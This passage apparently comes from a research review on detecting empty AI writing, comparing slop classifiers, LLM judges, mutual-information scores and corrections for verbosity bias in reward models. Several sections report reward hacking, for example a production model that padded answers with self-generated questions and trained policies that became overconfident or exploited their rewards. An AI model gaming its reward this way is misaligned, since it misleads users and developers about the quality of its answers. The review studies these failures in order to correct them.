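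They also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to highlight the faulty passages. A third of the characters it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found 22 per cent of what the editors had marked.

Noise in the editors' labels limits all of these results. The features are also incomplete, because Shaib and colleagues found no reliable automatic measure of relevance or coherence, both of which helped to predict the verdicts in news.

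### A reward model trained on expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a scorer, the Writing Quality Reward Model, on expert edits. Their data consist of 1,282 pairs of drafts and edits, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each text. They made four training examples from each of 1,000 pairs. In two, the model had to choose the better paragraph, with the order swapped so that position did not reveal the answer. In the other two, it had to score a single paragraph. The best version, a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large encoder, did better than a much larger Llama model trained on the same edits.

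They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets and report an accuracy of 74.3 per cent. This figure gives each dataset equal weight, although the five results vary widely. Weighting every comparison equally would give about 70 per cent.

| Comparison | Writing Quality Reward Model | Pangram, an AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human text against AI text | 99.8% | 100% |
| Long texts, human and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
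| Drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Crowd votes on AI answers | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The first row shows only that the model can tell human writing from AI writing, since the detector does equally well. The results on edits and on pairs of human texts show that the model clearly measures more than that difference. On the crowd votes, the model did no better than chance, perhaps partly because general readers and trained writers have different tastes.

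When two paragraphs scored within half a point of each other, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55 per cent of the time. When the scores differed by more than three points, the figure was 80 per cent. A single expert edit typically raised the score by 0.2, so the ranking is nearly random when two paragraphs differ by one improved sentence. This is a problem for training methods that compare several similar answers to one prompt, because many of the differences in score will be that small.

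One experiment suggests that the score responds to content as well as style. Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs by published authors and writing students to the training data, then scored stories written by language models. When the prompts contained about 30 words of instruction, the models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6. When the prompts contained about 180 words of detailed content, the three newest models reached about 7.0. But the extra detail came from human-written stories, so it may have included some of their phrasing.

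The score is a much weaker measure of slop. Shaib and colleagues applied the model to their own texts and found that its score had a correlation with the slop verdict of 0.25 in news and 0.15 in question answering, which means it accounts for about 6 and 2 per cent of the variation in the verdicts. It correlated more strongly with the number of passages that editors had highlighted, at 0.48 and 0.19. The weak result for question answering makes sense, because the verdicts there depended largely on factual errors and poor structure, and expert edits of fiction and personal essays contain few corrections of wrong answers to search queries.

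### Wording is easier to detect than missing content

Classifiers work best when the evidence is in the wording. Hedges in biology texts come from a short list of words, and the adjective alone is enough to identify most cases of hype. Puffery on Wikipedia was hard to detect until the classifier's input also included the locations of citations. Judging whether an answer is empty requires knowing what the reader asked and what a good answer would have contained, and most of these classifiers have neither piece of information.

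The scores alone don't prove this. They are based on different statistics and texts, and the labels for slop are much noisier than those for hedges, so some of the gap would remain even if emptiness were easy to detect. The failure of the density measures on simple sentences is better evidence because it doesn't depend on labels.

A model rewarded for avoiding puffery can improve its score by changing its wording without adding any content. If it removes "great" from "this is a great example of work", a puffery classifier has nothing left to flag, but the reader still doesn't know what the work is or why it is a good example. A penalty for puffery may be useful if another part of the reward checks whether the answer contains what the reader asked for.

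## Language models as judges of substance

An LLM judge can read the question as well as the answer, which most of the classifiers above could not do. It also takes its criteria in plain English, so researchers don't have to label thousands of examples first. That makes it the obvious tool for checking whether an answer contains what the reader asked for. However, its verdicts depend heavily on how the researcher phrases the task and what other information the judge receives.

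### Four ways to put the question

To get a single score, the researcher describes a scale and the judge places the answer on it. The scale has to separate the things the researcher cares about, but a verbosity scale in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) doesn't separate padding from useful detail. It gives 0 to the most concise answer possible and counts a long answer as verbose whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A penalty based on this scale would therefore punish thorough answers along with padded ones.

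A judge that chooses between two responses doesn't need a rating scale. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, used a typical prompt for this, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge to ignore length. The judge has to decide how much each quality counts, and to reward detail without rewarding length, although the two usually go together.

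A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. Much of the work then falls on whoever writes the criteria, because they must know in advance what a good answer contains.

In span extraction, the judge copies out the faulty passages. People can check its quotations against the text, but the judge has to decide both whether there is a fault and where it begins and ends.

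### Three models on the slop test

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 their editors' labelling guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text.

| Judge | κ with the editors | Precision | Recall | Texts called slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |

The editors called about 34 per cent of the texts slop, so a judge that picked texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. The kappas alone are weak evidence against the models, since the editors agreed with each other no better. The small number of flags is stronger evidence, because noise in the editors' labels could make a good judge look inaccurate but would not make it flag so few texts.

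These verdicts would make a poor reward. The judges accepted about nine in ten of the texts that the editors had rejected. In GRPO, a judge that flags 8 per cent of answers at random would pass all four answers in a group 72 per cent of the time. All four would then have an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

Language models did no better when asked to pick out passages. Shaib and colleagues give different figures for GPT-5 in their text and their table, but in both, at most 16 per cent of the characters it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found at most 19 per cent of what the editors had highlighted. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt hardly changed which passages it chose. The small model that the researchers had trained on the editors' highlights was about twice as precise. When o3-mini explained its choices, it focused on density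 and under-reported faults of relevance, coherence and tone.

Shaib and colleagues then asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, using news articles. It marked at least one passage in 80 per cent of the articles, against 82 per cent for people, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. This is about what chance would produce, since a judge that marked 80 per cent of the articles at random would have a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.80. The researchers, however, take the result to mean that the model largely agrees with people about which articles contain a problem. The results for individual codes look worse.

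| Code | Articles where people marked it | Articles where GPT-5 marked it | Precision of GPT-5's highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% | 0.05 |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% | 0.12 |
| Bias | 14% | 91% | 0.15 |
| Structure | 55% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Coherence | 32% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Tone | 56% | 77% | 0.15 |

Shaib and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.90 for whether an article has a density problem, but if GPT-5 marked density in every article and people did so in 32 per cent, F1 can be only about 0.48. The overall figure of 80 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a model that found a density problem in every article. GPT-5 was clearly poor at locating the faults exactly, since its highlights covered only about 3 per cent of what people had marked, averaged over the codes.

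The same model classified 8 per cent of texts as slop when the question was about the whole text, but flagged thin content in every news article when the question was about density. Asking a model to extract faulty passages may bias it towards finding some. The threshold changed with the wording of the question, so a developer who used either verdict as a reward would be choosing a threshold unintentionally.

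All three models are at least a year older than those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a retest on newer ones. Roongta and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their 2026 benchmark by counting repeated and inflated patterns in the text instead of judging usefulness. Newer models may well follow the guide better, but the editors' labels would be just as noisy.

### Meaningless sentences and generous raters

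An older experiment also found judges too lenient, and it shows more clearly what they overrate. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, repeated a psychological study in which 198 people had rated statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Thirty of the statements were pseudo-profound, meaning they were grammatical and sounded deep but had no real content. One was "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." People rated the thirty statements 2.56 on average, below the midpoint of the scale, while GPT-4 rated them 3.70.

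GPT-4 also rated mundane and motivational statements higher than people did, by an amount similar to its inflation of nonsense, and it ranked the three kinds in the same order as people. Uniform inflation does no harm in best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, but a filter that accepted everything above the midpoint would let much of the nonsense through. Several smaller models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, inflated the scores of nonsense more than those of the other statements, which would distort a ranking too.

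Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference. Including one or three rated examples in the prompt lowered its scores for the nonsense to human levels without changing its other scores. Examples had no such effect in the slop test. This may be because pseudo-profound sentences are so alike that a few examples show the pattern, while slop covers seven kinds of fault. Llama 2 gave higher ratings with RLHF than without it. Herrera-Berg and colleagues take this as a hint that training on human preferences makes models more credulous, but they compared only one pair of models. Nobody seems to have replicated the study on later models.

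### Telling an answer from a non-answer

Some judges only decide whether a reply gives any relevant information. The best-known early example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, for example by asking what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replies "No comment" is perfectly truthful by that definition, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative, meaning that they reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

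A prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20 to 58 per cent, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent. Nearly all of the increase in true answers therefore came from uninformative ones. The human participant's answers were both true and informative 87 per cent of the time.

Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on their own labels to judge whether answers are informative. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of labeling every answer informative. For each test, they trained it without any answers from the model family that wrote the test answers.

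| Source of the answers | Rule: always "informative" | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 63.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-3, prompt for long answers | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| UnifiedQA, a question-answering model | 64.5% | 86.3% |

The judge did best where many replies were non-answers, which tend to use the same few phrases. It did slightly worse than the rule on long answers, and Lin and colleagues report that it was strongly biased towards calling longer answers informative. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that searches the web before answering, used human raters instead because the model's answers differed too much from those the judge had learned from.

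Later work replaced the trained judge with a prompted model. *LoFiT* (2024) asked GPT-4 whether a response was relevant and informative and told it to ignore correctness. The prompt counts "I don't know" as informative if GPT-4 judges that it could not answer the question either, so the score for an abstention depends on the judge's knowledge.

This kind of judgement sets a low bar. Under the instructions to human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), an answer is informative if it contains any information potentially relevant to the question, even if that information is false. "7 years of bad luck" is therefore an informative answer to the question about breaking a mirror. A judge applying this standard can catch refusals and changes of subject, but has no reason to mark down an answer with one useful sentence and five empty ones.

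### Predicting one answer from another

A different approach doesn't ask for an opinion about quality at all. If two people review the same research paper and both have read it, each review should make the other easier to predict. A review full of remarks that would fit any paper should help much less. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turn this into a score, called GEM, with a quantity from information theory known as pointwise mutual information:

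PMI(x; y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Here x is the review being scored and y is another review of the same paper. P(y) is the probability that a language model assigns to y alone, and P(y | x) is the probability it assigns after reading x. If reading x raises the probability of a very short y from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the increase is a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Adding a stock opening to x would not make y any more predictable, so it should not raise the score. y must be informative about the paper, but it does not have to be an excellent review.

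One text can also help predict another for trivial reasons, such as a shared style or topic. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite both reviews in a uniform style before scoring them. A stricter version, GEM-S, also gives the scoring model the paper's abstract when computing both terms of the formula, so that repeating information from the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

The scores were tested on human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each review was altered, and the change in its score was measured in standard deviations. For comparison, GPT-4o served as an ordinary judge, scoring reviews against written criteria.

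| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

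A good score should fall after the first three changes, which remove information, and should not rise after the last three, which leave the content alone. The GPT-4o judge was most sensitive to missing sentences, but its score rose significantly after both kinds of rephrasing and after padding. Its largest mistake was giving higher scores to the abstract-only reviews, which are fluent but have very little content. Some of that gain may come from judges' preference for model-written prose, since another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote those reviews.

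The ordinary GPT-4o judge did at least as well as GEM-S on reviews that nobody had manipulated. Xu and colleagues compared both sets of scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews, and the correlation was 0.54 for the judge and 0.48 for GEM-S. The argument for using mutual information therefore depends mainly on texts that someone has changed to raise the judge's score, which are the kind a policy produces during training.

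GEM needs access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo replace them with a question that any model can answer, namely whether two responses come from the same source. Some of the pairs really do, and the researchers make the rest by shuffling. The score is

true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

If the judge recognises 80 per cent of the real pairs and rejects 90 per cent of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.70. Guessing gives zero. A result called the data processing inequality gives the measure some theoretical protection. It implies that a writer who reworks her text without looking at the source again cannot increase the information it shares with somebody else's.

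Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini write translations, summaries and peer reviews under about 30 different instructions for each of ten datasets. Some instructions asked for faithful work, sometimes in an unusual style, and others asked for distortion or minimal effort. The same model then judged the results. The same-source question separated good work from bad by more than half a standard deviation on all ten datasets. A pairwise quality judge that could not see the source did so on only four, and on three it scored the bad work higher. In one set of news summaries, its scores averaged 0.78 for versions with an invented conspiracy theory and 0.12 for the human-written references.

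When given the source, the quality judge passed on nine of the ten datasets and beat the same-source question on two of them. Much of the ordinary judge's failure thus came from lacking the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a judge flagged a bad answer only after it was also shown three source passages.

For single items the advantage was smaller. The same-source score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on translation and summarization but only 0.54, close to guessing, on peer reviews, the task for which Xu and colleagues had designed their score. Padding hardly affected the same-source score (0.77 before, 0.76 after) or the judge that was given the source (0.66 before, 0.65 after). The padding was a fixed string of the letter X, so this result is weak evidence of how either would handle the plausible filler that a language model would write. Inserting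 short codes at regular intervals had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.54 for the judge and 0.71 for the same-source score.

Both methods measure the information that reviews share, so two reviewers earn credit for making the same mistake, and a correct observation earns nothing if only one of them makes it. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would get the highest score. They also found that several large models outscored human reviewers under GEM, probably because the models repeated strengths and weaknesses already stated in the papers. When the researchers gave the scoring model a summary of those points, the human reviewers scored highest.

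If the same-source score were used as a reward, a policy could also make a match more likely by filling its answers with details from the source, useful or not. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because the policy would be adding information from the source. Robertson and Koyejo did not test whether this happens. *PromptNCE* (2026), which estimates pointwise mutual information by prompting alone, also uses the estimates to evaluate texts, not to train models.

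### Why narrow questions get better agreement

Judges do much better when the category is narrow and the prompt describes it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked judges whether each chatbot response was an example of one named rule violation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) asked them what happened to a claim after a user disputed it. The table compares these results with those for the exam marking and the slop verdicts.

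| Task | κ, judge with people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Exam criteria (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Named violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Fate of a disputed claim (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Slop or not (Shaib and colleagues) | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.11 |

The judges' agreement with people roughly follows people's agreement with each other. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found the same when models and people recorded how research papers describe their human annotators. The best model matched the reference labels 79.9 per cent of the time, and two people matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the reference labels were settled by discussion and were more reliable than any one person's.

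A judge has less to decide when checking a text for a described category than when giving an overall verdict. To call a text empty, a judge has to decide which faults count, how to weigh them and how much is too much, and Shaib and colleagues' editors disagreed about how to weigh the faults. With an exam criterion, the judge only has to decide whether the answer contains a certain point. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues' judge matched people more often on unverified claims than on empty rhetoric.

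Splitting emptiness into parts is not enough if the parts are still matters of degree. Density is narrower than slop, but the guide sets no limit on words per idea, and GPT-5 flagged every article. A criterion such as "names a training method that would improve a marathon time" avoids this problem, but each question needs its own criterion.

Narrow criteria do not remove leniency either. When the judge in *BLUEX v2* disagreed with the human markers, it had usually accepted a criterion they had marked as unmet. *BLUEX v2* calls this the preferable direction of error for ranking models, but, as with the puffery classifiers, it is the worse direction when the scores are used as a reward.

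## Why reward models favour long, vague and flattering answers

A reward model is trained on which answer people chose, not why they chose it, so any feature that often accompanies the chosen answer can raise the score. Length is the best-studied example. Longer answers often deserve their higher scores because they contain more information. A preference for length is verbosity bias only when the extra words add no information, and the main difficulty in correcting the bias is telling these two cases apart.

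### Verbosity bias in 2023

The first careful measurements used models that developers have long since replaced. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose between chatbot conversations that people had already compared. They defined bias as

P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter one) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer one)

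The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, so both judges disagreed with people much more often when people had preferred the shorter conversation.

Some of that gap could arise even if the judge were unbiased. Suppose the longer conversation is really better in 70 per cent of pairs and the human labels are wrong in 20 per cent. A perfect judge would then disagree with 37 per cent of the labels that favour the shorter conversation and 10 per cent of those that favour the longer one, so its measured "bias" would be 0.27.

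Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came just from longer answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers from the WebGPT project, upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-labelled dialogues (RLCD). They sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group.

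| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. The method counts any useful information in the extra words as an effect of length, so the result doesn't show that the added text was empty.

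The length-only reward in the table was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens earns 0.75 whatever its content. This reward did about as well as the learned one. Bias in the judging cannot fully explain the result, although the judges were language models and may favour longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model ruled out repetition, so the trained model filled the space with more descriptive writing.

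The reward models exaggerated a weak preference for longer answers in their training data. In WebGPT's pairs, people had chosen the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training examples that were easy for the reward model. The model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, and its few confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

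### Current reward models err in both directions

Developers have since filtered their preference data to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

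| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa's scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of the same length, and it gave longer text higher scores. The four newer models penalised padding, which is reasonable, but so heavily that a shorter wrong answer often scored higher than a padded correct one.

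The same four models can still favour length elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, their scores had a rank correlation with length of between 0.27 and 0.47, though this may be partly because the longer responses there are better. Among 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the correlation was slightly positive for three models and slightly negative for the fourth.

LLM judges vary too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five and reports that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually recognised real content, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one in at least 88 per cent of cases.

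The older bias towards length also persists in industrial use. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's model that learned to generate extra questions and answer them because its reward model gave long outputs higher scores. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

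### What a length penalty removes

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

r′ = r − αL

Here L is the answer's length in tokens and α is the penalty per token. The trouble is that the penalty applies equally to padding and to explanation. Suppose a user asks how to bleed a radiator. The plain answer is to open the valve with a key and close it when water appears. A padded answer adds remarks on the importance of a warm home. A fuller one adds that the heating should be off first, because the water can scald, and that the boiler may need more pressure afterwards. A reward model with a mild verbosity bias might score them like this:

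| Answer | Tokens | r | r′ with α = 0.01 | r′ with α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Padded | 140 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| With the safety explanation | 180 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer scores higher than the plain one. With α at 0.01 it scores lower, but so does the answer that warns about scalding. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the answer with the warning would be the only one above the group's mean without the penalty, but would fall below the mean with it, and training would make it less likely.

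A penalty of α = 0.005 ranks all three answers correctly, but it won't suit every question. If another question needs an explanation that adds 400 tokens and raises r by 1.0, the explained answer outscores the bare one only if α is below 0.0025. With α that low, the padded radiator answer scores highest again, so no single value of α works for both questions.

Newer methods therefore adjust the penalty to the question. The company with the self-questioning model scaled each reward by the answer's length relative to another model's answer to the same prompt, and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes a length term that can favour either shorter or longer answers. It splits the sampled answers to a question into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards the length direction of whichever half is more accurate. This requires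 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, so it is little help in judging whether an essay is empty.

For open-ended writing, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, keep length out of the reward altogether. They first compute each answer's advantage, A, from quality alone, and then add a bonus:

A′ = A + λh

The value h is above zero only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. The scale λ grows when the good answers are close in quality. This kind of bonus cannot cause a good answer to be punished or a bad one to be rewarded for being short. Weng and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put length into the reward, changed the sign of 11.7 per cent of advantages when the rewards were finely graded and 0.3 per cent when they were simply high or low.

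In training, the method shortened outputs by about 30 per cent and kept 98 to 102 per cent of the quality gain, while two earlier methods kept 68 to 76 per cent. An LLM judge scored much of that quality, so the judge's own bias towards length may affect the comparison. The method also relies entirely on the reward model to measure quality. In the radiator example, it would protect the safety explanation, the only answer with a positive advantage, but still rank the padded answer above the plain one.

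### Taking length out of a comparison

When the aim is to compare models, not train them, length can be removed statistically. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with a logistic regression:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δlength / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

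The first term is the general quality of the two models. The second is the effect of the difference in length, where that difference is divided by its usual spread, s. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how strongly it affects each model. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate. If the three terms are 0.1, 0.6 and −0.1, the model's chance of winning is 65 per cent, which falls to 50 per cent without the length term.

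The length correction was tested by comparing the ordinary answers of a version of GPT-4 with those it gave when asked to be concise or verbose. Without the correction, the win rate was 22.9 per cent for concise answers and 64.3 per cent for verbose ones. With it, the rates were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this improvement was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the users who vote may also favour longer answers.

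The regression does not distinguish between the reasons longer answers win. When they win because they contain more, correcting for length also removes some of the credit they deserve. Dubois and colleagues also had to restrain the length term to prevent developers from cheating by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes the poor results to length.

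*RM-Bench* (2024) used the corrected benchmark to compare policies trained with different reward models. When the benchmark controlled for length, policies tended to gain more if their reward model preferred a concise correct answer to a verbose wrong one.

### Separate scores for length and quality

Another approach is to give the reward model somewhere to put its preference for length and then discard it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the reward:

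r = r_Q + r_L

The sum has to predict people's choices in the usual way. A second loss shapes the two parts:

loss = |corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

This pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and makes the length score correlate with length as strongly as possible. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they draw on different features. Chen and colleagues train the policy using only the quality score, r_Q.

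The correlation of r_Q with length fell to −0.03, and overall accuracy on human preferences hardly changed (70.1 to 69.2 per cent). But accuracy fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent when people had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent, still below chance, when they had chosen the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78 per cent and ODIN in about 73 per cent, so ODIN removed less than half of the excess over the human rate.

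The correlation can be near zero even if that bias remains, because Chen and colleagues calculate it over answers to many different prompts. Suppose the reward model gives the longer of two answers to the same question a higher score, but gives lower scores overall to answers to questions that need long ones. The two effects can cancel out in the pooled data and hide the preference for length within each prompt.

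Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the problem in another published correction, which fits reward against length over many prompts and subtracts the trend. The correction cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

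### When the correction creates another fault

Correcting for length can shorten answers and still do harm, because length is tied to other features of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted up to eight points of reward per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so ordinary RLHF was not the cause. One likely reason is that qualifications add words, and reward models tend to penalise them even without a length penalty.

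Flattery may also take fewer words than criticism. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 responses by eight models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on length could favour them. However, flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

Overcorrecting for length can also make answers longer. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a model trained with no length correction wrote answers 35 per cent shorter, and one trained with the full correction wrote answers 34 per cent longer. Both models were exploiting the reward.

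Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature, because the same corrected reward can lead different starting models to different kinds of answer, which the fixed set may not contain. Researchers need to train a policy, or at least select its best answers, and then measure several features of the output. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

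### Five features tested one at a time

Vagueness and flattery are harder to study than length because a program can't simply count them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time: length, structure (lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

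Rewriting can change an answer in unplanned ways, for example by making it smoother. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the altered answer again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, so both had been through the same process. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature.

They calculated two figures for every feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature:

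skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s(altered) > s(base)]

Here s is the model's score, and 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model's preference conflicts with the human majority:

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[model prefers altered] − 1[people prefer altered]|

A high skew is not a fault if people share the preference. The four reward models in the study chose the more structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. But the models chose the longer answer in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent for people.

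The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average across the five features, and in over 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon. If the models and people had chosen the jargon version at their actual rates but independently of each other, they would have conflicted on about 49 per cent of pairs. The models therefore agreed with people about jargon no more often than would be expected by chance.

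People were mildly put off by features that the reward models clearly favoured. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with human choice was −0.12 and the correlation with the reward model's choice was +0.36.

People favoured the sycophantic answer in about 50 per cent of pairs, and the reward models favoured it slightly less often. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs.

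The human labels limit how much these figures can show. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three people choose the same answer and two-thirds when only two do. Three people choosing at random would average 71 to 75 per cent on this scale, depending on how often they called a tie. Actual agreement was 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, so a reward model could hardly have matched those majorities well. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but those questions required knowledge of language technology, so the judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing.

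The rewrites may also have changed more than one feature. In the example of vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. Reward models strongly favour lists, so the formatting may explain part of their apparent preference for vague answers.

### How far the training data explain the bias

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can learn to use such imbalances as a shortcut and rely on it much more than the annotators did, as happened with length on WebGPT.

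This explanation fits structure and jargon better than vagueness. In the training pairs, vagueness had about the same relationship with annotators' choices as with those of the study's own judges, who preferred specific answers, so annotators don't seem to have rewarded vagueness directly. The reward models may have learned to favour it through something that accompanies it, such as lists or breadth of coverage, but the study doesn't test that.

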